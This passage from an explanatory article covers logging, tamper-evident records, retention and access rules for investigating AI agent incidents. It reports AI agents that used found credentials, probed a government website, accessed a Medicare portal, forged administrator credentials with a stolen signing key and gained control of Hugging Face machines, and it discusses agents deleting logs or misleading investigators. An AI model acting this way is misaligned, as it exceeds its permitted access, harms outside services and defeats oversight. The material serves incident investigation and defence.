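| It found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records | The same text, and the portal's log of requests | OpenAI and Services Australia |
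| The agent created a small test file | The history of files on the server | Services Australia |
| It found no evidence of continuing access | The server's logs from June onwards | Services Australia |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports the prime minister as saying that Services Australia had said the agent wrote files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that claim. OpenAI's transcript could show the agent asked the server to create one file, but the server's records are better evidence of how many files it created and whether they are still there.

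The delay made those records more important and may have made them harder to get, because old logs are often deleted. Services Australia added to the delay. It checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, says the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although OpenAI had offered supporting evidence in the email.

### Searching months of old runs

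According to Information Age, OpenAI said the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Nobody can read that many transcripts, so what such a review finds depends on what the reviewers search for. A search limited to security tests would have missed the Medicare agent, which was researching public spending.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which relies on reporting by The New York Times, describes three further cases from the review that involved US agencies. In one, an agent used login details it had found online to get information from the Census Bureau. The information was public, so a log of the returned data would look harmless unless it also recorded where the login details came from.

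In another case, agents posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on an online forum. The agency's log could at most show that somebody had downloaded the data. An investigator would need the agents' transcripts or the forum's records to learn that agents had posted it there.

The third case is less certain. Transluce, an AI security firm, said that an OpenAI agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website. OpenAI was still investigating. The department reviewed its systems and found no evidence of an effect on its website or databases. Both accounts could be true, since a failed attempt may change nothing. The department would have to search its log of refused requests, if it keeps one, to find the attempt itself.

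OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research, and that none of the three US cases amounted to a breach. It also said the review was ongoing, so the number of known cases is a minimum and can't yet show how often agents behave this way. Calculating a meaningful rate would also require knowing how many runs OpenAI had searched adequately, rather than how many it had stored.

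### Finding the step that went wrong

Even with a full log, an investigator has to find the step that caused the failure. Who&When, a test set published in 2025, contains logs of failed runs in which several agents worked together. In each log, people marked the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best automatic method tested identified this step in only 14.2% of cases.

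That result comes from older models, so it is not a reliable guide to current ones. Shah and Kathrotia's 2026 prototype did far better, but on different tasks and with planted faults, which are easier to work with than real incidents. Comparing the two results therefore does not measure progress. The prototype also outperformed OpenTelemetry-style spans on the same runs, which suggests that the fields in a record can matter as much as the reader's ability.

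The investigation by Wijk and colleagues gives a better idea of how well models analyze a real incident. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading and failed to highlight the most important findings.

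Using GPT-5.6 Sol in the investigation also created a conflict of interest, because it was one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it read. They noticed no instance of this, but doubt they would have. Where possible, an investigator should use a model that had no part in the incident, or at least have a second model check a sample of the first one's findings.

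Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they say that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time they had. The human investigators misread the logs too. They first took "PHASEONE" in the messages for a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines. According to Hugging Face, the analysis then took hours instead of days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials left the company. It advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

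This is difficult partly because the transcript may omit the responsible step. In the lamp manual example, where the harness replaced the manual with a summary, a reader of the transcript would probably blame the answer at step 40. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive error was the summary at step 25, which the transcript might not include.

The July attack raises the same problem on a larger scale. The agents would not have reached Hugging Face as they did if OpenAI had stopped the evaluations on 27 June and kept them off until its staff understood the message board. The staff's decision about the evaluations would be in the notes of the people who handled the alert. An investigator who read only the agents' transcripts would have to look for the decisive error among the agents' actions, and would probably choose one from July.

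For this reason, investigators should list the entries that support each conclusion about a cause, so that others can check them without reading everything. They should also state which records they searched, so that later readers know whether the conclusion leaves out changes made by the harness or decisions made by staff.

### What a hash chain exposes

An investigator also needs to know whether anybody changed the log after the event. A hash chain, as in Shah and Kathrotia's design, makes such changes visible because each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If H is the hash function, the hashes of three entries are:

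h1 = H(entry 1)

h2 = H(entry 2, h1)

h3 = H(entry 3, h2)

Applied to the refund that timed out, with invented and shortened hashes, the log would look like this:

```
1  14:02:07  call_A  refund $120  sent   previous=none  hash=a41c
2  14:02:17  call_A  timeout             previous=a41c  hash=7be0
3  14:02:20  call_B  refund $120  sent   previous=7be0  hash=d953
```

If an employee later changes the amount in entry 1 to $12, a program that checks the log will compute the entry's hash as 3f88 instead of a41c. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with 3f88, it will no longer match the a41c in entry 2. The program would also detect the deletion of entry 2, because entry 3 would still contain the deleted entry's hash.

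The employee could instead recompute the hashes. Entry 2 would then contain 3f88 and get a new hash, which would change entry 3's hash too. The chain would be consistent, but its last hash would no longer be d953. Anyone who had noted d953 beforehand could tell that somebody had rewritten the log, but without such a record the change would go unnoticed.

Removing the latest entries is even easier. If someone deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and the record no longer shows the second refund request. The shop can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party. If it does this hourly, someone with full control of the log could still rewrite the entries made since the last report.

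A hash chain does not show that an entry was true when it was written. If a faulty harness sends a request for $120 but records $12, the chain preserves the wrong amount. It also cannot reveal a call that the harness never logged. If the harness had failed to log call_B, the chain would have two entries and still pass every check. An agent that can influence what the harness records can therefore mislead an investigator without breaking the chain.

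### Separate storage and signed receipts

Separate storage protects the entries themselves. As soon as the harness writes an entry, it sends a copy to a system that accepts new entries but does not let the harness change or delete old ones. A hash chain would only show that somebody had tampered with the refund entry, but a separate copy would still contain the original amount.

Copying entries to another system immediately also prevents some accidental losses. Restarts of the agents' environments had left gaps in many of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read. Entries already copied would have survived a restart, but anything the agent did while the connection was down could still be missing.

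Logs have to be stored where the agent can't reach them. In the July incident, agents gained administrator access to the package service and, on 19 July, to a group of machines connected to it. If OpenAI had kept its only logs on those machines, the agents could have deleted them. The log store therefore needs its own administrators and credentials, and the harness's credential should only allow it to add entries.

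Separate storage will still preserve a false entry. To detect one, an investigator needs evidence from somebody other than the harness, and a signed receipt from the tool can provide it. The tool creates the signature with a private key that only it has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. For the refund, the payment service could return this with its reply:

```
RECEIPT  call=call_A  request_hash=6c2f  amount=120.00
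         refund=R-310  time=14:02:09Z  signed_by=payment-service
```

If the harness's log records $12, the receipt contradicts it. The harness cannot produce a valid receipt for a refund that never took place, and the payment company cannot easily deny a refund it has signed for. An investigator can use the hash of the request to check that the receipt belongs to that exact request. A receipt containing the hash of the reply would likewise show whether the manufacturer sent the text that the shop stored as the lamp's manual.

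In the refund example, the payment service's reply never reached the harness, and a receipt sent with it would have been lost too. The harness should be able to request the receipt again with the idempotency key. A dishonest operator could also discard unfavorable receipts. If the service numbers each customer's receipts, a jump from 41 to 43 shows that one is missing. The most recent receipts could still disappear without leaving a gap, so an investigator should ask the service for the latest number.

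The signature proves only what the service stated. A faulty payment service could sign a receipt for a refund that never reached the bank, and finding the error would require the bank's records. The signature is also unreliable if somebody else has obtained the private key. OpenAI reports that agents obtained a signing key for its package service and used it to create administrator credentials that the service accepted. If the service had used the same key to sign receipts, the agents could have forged those too. A service should therefore use a separate key for receipts and keep it on a system that neither the agent nor the service's ordinary administrators can read.

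## How much to keep, for how long, and who may read it

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete activity logs for an initial period, then delete them unless investigators need them for longer. The argument for keeping everything at first is that developers cannot predict what will cause the next incident, and that the deciding evidence is often in the tool interaction and cannot be recreated afterwards. If so, a developer who chooses in advance what to record will sometimes leave out the entry needed to explain an incident.

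### The three premises and their objections

The premise about prediction is the strongest. Agents combine tools, other agents and outside data as they run. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the conditions behind an incident may therefore never have existed during development or testing. Before the damp-room mistake, few shops would have listed the length of a lamp's manual as a risk to log.

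*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues instead that companies should log at a suitable level of detail, leaving out some reasoning steps and tool calls, and concentrate on high-stakes work. An agent that checks loan applications would get more attention than one that summarises meeting notes. This is good advice for live monitoring, where people have to review the alerts. It is less convincing for investigations, because choosing in advance which fields to log assumes that failures are predictable. Srikumar and Nguyen raise the same objection to restricting agents instead of monitoring them.

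The refund, the shopping cart and the PocketOS deletion support the premise about tool interactions, because in each case the model's messages alone could not show what had happened. But the records that can show this also contain secrets and other people's data. An agent that searches a user's inbox for a delivery notice may read messages from a doctor, a colleague and a relative who never agreed to have their messages logged.

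Stored data can also reach people the developer never intended. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs for The New York Times' copyright suit, including chats that users had erased. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI test, declined to run verified tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the company's retention rule would have exposed its private questions. Logs are still as useful to investigators, but the risk of exposure is a reason to limit who can read them and to delete them on time. For very sensitive material, such as medical records, it may be a reason not to keep the text at all.

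Replay is the main challenge to the premise that evidence cannot be recreated. A developer with the raw reply and the exact version of the harness can rerun the trimming code and recover the text that the model received, so storing that text as well would be wasteful. Repeating the agent's run from a snapshot is less reliable. The model may behave differently, as the 50 repeated runs in *Divergent Paths* showed, or it may be unavailable, as OpenAI's research model was after the July attack. Outside services are even harder to replay, since the manufacturer may have changed the manual. Developers therefore have reason to drop copies that ordinary code can rebuild exactly, as long as they keep the code and its inputs.

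Pustozerova and colleagues add that manipulated input may exist only briefly, before or during a run, and be gone after the incident. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also acknowledges that nobody can reconstruct an incident purely in retrospect.

### What complete records cost to store

Srikumar and Nguyen's example of the cost is a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. They say that retaining and processing a record of every step becomes impractical, but give no figures. A rough estimate is easy to make:

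storage = days kept × runs per day × (calls × (call size + result size) + snapshots × snapshot size)

Suppose a large online shop has these invented but plausible numbers:

- 10,000 runs a day, with 40 tool calls each
- 500 bytes for the record of a call, close to the 524-byte average in Shah and Kathrotia's prototype
- 20 kilobytes for an average result
- 41 snapshots a run, one at the start and one after each call, each a screenshot of 500 kilobytes
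- a storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

| Record | New data per day | Held after 30 days | Held after 183 days | Monthly storage at 183 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls only | 0.2 GB | 6 GB | 37 GB | $0.73 |
| Calls and results | 8.2 GB | 246 GB | 1,501 GB | $30 |
| Calls, results and snapshots | 213 GB | 6,396 GB | 39,016 GB | $780 |

Even the largest record costs about a quarter of a cent per run. Screenshots make up 96% of that record. If the tools returned the cart as two kilobytes of data instead of a screenshot, the full record would take up about 9 gigabytes a day, hardly more than a record of calls and results alone.

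Logging every input in full can undo these savings, because each input repeats most of the previous one. The 40 results appear a total of 820 times across 41 inputs, including the one for the final answer. A harness that stores every copy would need 164 gigabytes a day for results, while one that stores each result once and refers to it would need 8.

The estimate leaves out indexing, searching, backups and staff. If a log-analysis product charged $0.50 for each gigabyte it took in, the full record would cost another $3,200 a month, about four times as much as storing it. A company can store the full record without analysing all of it, though the price of analysis is probably why complete logging seems unaffordable. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic cut the extra computation for one safety filter from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough one only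 on the part that looked risky. A company could likewise do a quick search of the logs from every run and a detailed search only where the first finds something, while keeping the stored record complete.

For an agent that works mainly with text, cost is a weak reason to discard tool results after a few days. Cutting back on screenshots and video would save more. Privacy is a more serious constraint than cost on keeping any of these records.

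### What a smaller or safer record loses

Redaction removes sensitive text before or after the harness stores it. If a customer complains that a lamp went to the wrong address, and the log shows "[ADDRESS]" in the order and in the agent's call to the carrier, an investigator cannot tell whether the two addresses were the same. Replacing each address with a keyed fingerprint, as with credentials, would let the investigator compare them without keeping the addresses themselves. Redaction can also remove the cause of an incident from the log. An attacker might type an instruction to the agent into the delivery notes, and a filter that blanks out delivery notes as personal data would delete the only copy of that instruction.

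The shop can keep the text in separate encrypted storage. The ordinary log then contains the tool, time, outcome and a hash, and anyone who needs the text has to ask for the key. An investigator loses nothing as long as both the stored text and the key survive. If the shop encrypts each customer's content with a different key, it can delete one customer's data everywhere, including in backups, by destroying that key. The hash chain stays valid because it covers the hashes, not the text. Destroying the key would also erase evidence of fraud by that customer, so the shop needs to check for open investigations first.

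Sampling means keeping only a fraction of the records. Srikumar and Nguyen cite NetFlow, a network monitoring system that may log one packet of data in every 1,000. Sampling works well for estimating how common something is, but poorly for investigating a particular event. Suppose a fault affects one run in 10,000, which for the shop is one run a day. If the shop kept a random 1% of its runs, it would have a record of the fault about once every 100 days, and if a customer complained, there would be a 99% chance that the shop had no record of that customer's run.

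Sampling whole runs instead of individual calls keeps related calls together. If the program keeps each call with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, it will have both call_A and call_B from the duplicate refund only 1% of the time.

Keeping records of risky actions for longer reserves storage for the cases with the most at stake. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention, even without a reported incident, for agents that help with financial decisions, have access to accounts for online purchases, or read material about weapons. A shop might keep records of refunds for a year and records of lookups for a week. But in the bathroom case, the decisive record was a lookup of a public manual, which almost any ranking of risk would put low. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had a research task, which might also have been ranked low.

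Two changes make tiers less likely to miss such cases. One is to classify whole runs instead of single calls, so that if step 30 is a refund, the record of what the agent read at step 3 is also kept. The other is to keep everything for the initial period and decide what to delete only at the end of it. By then complaints, alerts and corrections may have come in, so the decision can use some knowledge of what happened instead of relying entirely on a forecast.

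Coding agents' logs need a further retention rule, because a fault an agent introduces may stay in a program for years. Kainan and Hershman propose linking each session's log to the resulting code change with a signed statement that contains the log's hash and location. With that link, a developer could keep the log for as long as the code is in use. The signature would reveal edits to the log but, as they acknowledge, would not stop anyone from deleting it.

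### Retention terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

A developer that keeps no logs of its own can't fully rely on the model provider's copy, which covers only what passed through the model and usually expires soon.

OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of stored data for its API, which developers use to access its models. Abuse monitoring logs help it detect misuse and may contain prompts, responses and the results of automatic checks. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Application state is the data a feature needs to work, and how long OpenAI keeps it depends on the feature. The Responses API, for instance, stores responses for at least 30 days by default.

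Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal requirements, special agreements and usage policy enforcement. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a stricter default, under which the company retains conversation content only for certain models and features. Thirty days may be only the upper limit, but a developer who relies on Anthropic's copy should check the contract.

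| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API prompts and responses | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring; some features store them too | Deleted within 30 days, or not retained by default |
| Sessions of agents the company hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Content flagged as misuse | Longer than 30 days where reasonably necessary | Up to 2 years; the classifier's scores up to 7 years |
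| Zero retention | With approval; unavailable for hosted agents | With approval; unavailable for hosted agents and, by default, for the newest Fable and Mythos models |

Zero data retention means the provider does not store prompts and responses once it has processed the request, but OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions. OpenAI retains an image that its filter identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years.

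Agents often use tools that these agreements don't cover. According to Anthropic, a customer with zero retention can still use an ineligible feature, but that feature's own retention rules then apply. One such feature is code execution on Anthropic's servers, which keeps container data for up to 30 days. OpenAI warns that data sent to an outside Model Context Protocol server falls under that server's policy. The shop could therefore have zero retention for the model while the payment company kept a record of the customer's name and refund for years.

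When the agent operates a browser or a shell on the developer's own machines, Anthropic doesn't store the screenshots or files, so the developer's log may be the only lasting record of what the tool returned. Ezell and colleagues accept that zero retention can rule out a fuller investigation, but suggest that strict rules on who is eligible for it could reduce some incidents, particularly misuse. A developer with a good harness log loses less under zero retention, mainly an independent copy to check the log against.

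Retention can vary widely between one provider's products. Anthropic's Compliance API lets organisations review how their staff use its products. Where it covers sessions on users' own machines, from apps such as Cowork and Claude Code, Anthropic stores the transcripts for six years by default, though organisations can set a shorter period. One team in a company could therefore have transcripts that last six years while another team, using a different product, has none.

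### The dispute over the newest models

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for models it considers especially capable. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors up to version 5.2. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that retention is required because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, and each looks unremarkable to a filter that examines it alone.

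This is close to the argument for complete agent logs, but Anthropic's purpose is to detect misuse as it develops, and 30 days may be enough for that. Investigators want to explain an event that somebody has already noticed, which can take longer.

Some regulated companies found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company consulted more than 100 of them and designed an alternative that leaves the data in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can choose to use its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. The customer pays its cloud company for storing, reading and moving the data. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, and let eligible customers use Fable models with zero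 retention in the meantime.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across requests and report only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI. OpenAI staff do not receive the text, even when the system flags it, but the customer can choose to share more. OpenAI's current API terms also let it withdraw zero retention for particular models after giving affected customers written notice, and in one variant its staff may review flagged content.

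Both designs protect customers' privacy much better than a central store. But they leave the copy an investigator needs most with the customer, who may be the victim, the careless deployer or the attacker. They also make it harder to investigate a fault that affects many customers. If forty shops each have one odd refund in their own encrypted logs, the provider might receive forty short warnings, or none if the pattern is not on its list, and someone would have to ask every shop for its transcript.

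### Thirty days and the time it takes to notice

The Medicare case shows how a 30-day limit can be too short. OpenAI discovered the 18 June access in August, at least 44 days later. It could do so because it had kept its internal runs, to which the 30-day terms for API customers do not apply. If a customer's agent had done the same thing, and both the customer and the provider had deleted the transcript after 30 days, it would have been gone on 18 July and the search in August would have found nothing.

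An affected service has to keep its own server logs at least until somebody tells it that it was affected, which took 83 days for Services Australia.

A short retention limit can also delete the records of early warning signs. One of OpenAI's teams noticed agents' messages in the package service in late May, about seven weeks before the company connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. A 30-day limit would have deleted the May transcripts by the end of June.

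Two delays are too few to set a general limit. PocketOS lost its database in seconds and presumably found out soon afterwards, but a planted memory may do nothing for months. Pustozerova and colleagues think even six months may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually, and they consider it an open question how much activity to log before and after an incident. On this evidence, a developer whose agents can reach other people's systems should keep calls and results, which are cheap to store, for more than 30 days, and might reasonably keep screenshots for less time.

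Whatever the retention period, someone must be able to stop logs from being deleted. A program that deletes logs every night will keep doing so during an investigation unless an employee places a hold on the relevant runs. The hold also needs to cover the separate content store and the encryption keys, and the developer should immediately ask the tool provider to preserve its logs.

### What European law requires

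The EU AI Act has logging duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, while the shop's delivery agent probably would not. Three provisions matter here:

- Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page.
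- Under the EU AI Act's *Article 19*, providers must keep those logs, to the extent that they control them. The period has to suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.
- Article 26(6) gives deployers a similar duty, which the appliedAI Institute also summarises as a minimum of six months.

Under the Act, the provider is roughly the company that develops the system. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

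None of these provisions specifies which fields to log for a tool call, so a provider could keep a six-month log of tool names and times and leave out the arguments, results and tool state. A regulator or court would have to judge whether that log made the system traceable enough for its purpose to satisfy Article 12. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in draft in 2025 and could eventually supply more detail.

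The duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment systems, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

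Pustozerova and colleagues read Article 73's separate duty to report serious incidents as still applying from 2 August 2026. If so, for the next 16 months a provider of a stand-alone system may have to report an incident without yet having had a duty under the Act to log the events that led to it. Harm triggers the reporting duty, so if an agent is attacked but causes no harm, authorities might never learn of the attack.

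But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, favours keeping less. It requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose (data minimization) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. "To investigate wrong refunds, which customers report within six months" is a stronger purpose than "we might need it one day", and it also implies a deletion date and a reason to leave out data unrelated to refunds. Pustozerova and colleagues write that nobody has yet studied the trade-off between forensic value, storage and minimization in depth. Until somebody does, a developer should write down why it keeps each kind of content and for how long.

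### Who can demand the records

Users in the EU have the strongest general right to see what is recorded about them. Under the GDPR, a person can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, which would include a customer's chat with a shop's agent and the refund the agent issued. People who never used the agent have the same right, such as a customer's relative whose email it read. The right does not cover everything in the file, because the shop may have to protect other people's data and its own trade secrets. The customer may also receive a copy of their personal data without the rest of the log.

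Affected services have a weaker claim to the records. A company whose website an agent has damaged usually has no contract with the agent's developer, and the most useful parts of the transcript, such as the instructions and reasoning, are not personal data about the company. It can ask for the records, complain to an authority or go to court. Services Australia was in this position until OpenAI contacted it and offered supporting evidence.

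Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 21 will let a competent authority that gives reasons request the automatically generated logs that a provider controls. Courts can already order a company to hand over or preserve records, as in the New York Times case. OpenAI said that zero-retention customers were unaffected in that case because it had never stored their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* raises the question of whether a party suing an AI company could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers. Neither company had answered that question.

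Independent investigators generally need the developer's permission to read its records. METR and Redwood Research, for example, read OpenAI's transcripts on terms agreed with OpenAI. Ezell and colleagues want developers to set up secure access programmes in advance, which could include visits to the company's premises, special interfaces to the model and technical support. Such programmes would shorten the delay after an incident, but the developer would still decide who gets access unless a law gave someone else that power.

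Fear of exposure can discourage reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation law, which makes reporting compulsory, avoids punishing the people who report and requires identifying details to be removed. For AI agents, they suggest different levels of disclosure for a public report, an attempt to reproduce the incident and a court case. A public report would use categories instead of narrative. Each category must be broad enough to fit several incidents, because an unusual combination of details can identify an unnamed company.

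Developers also need to limit which of their own staff can read the logs. For data it retains from its most capable models, Anthropic says that none of its staff can read conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automatic flag, and each access is recorded in a tamper-proof log. A shop could do the same on a smaller scale. Support staff would see that a refund timed out, while an investigator would need a recorded reason to open the customer's messages.
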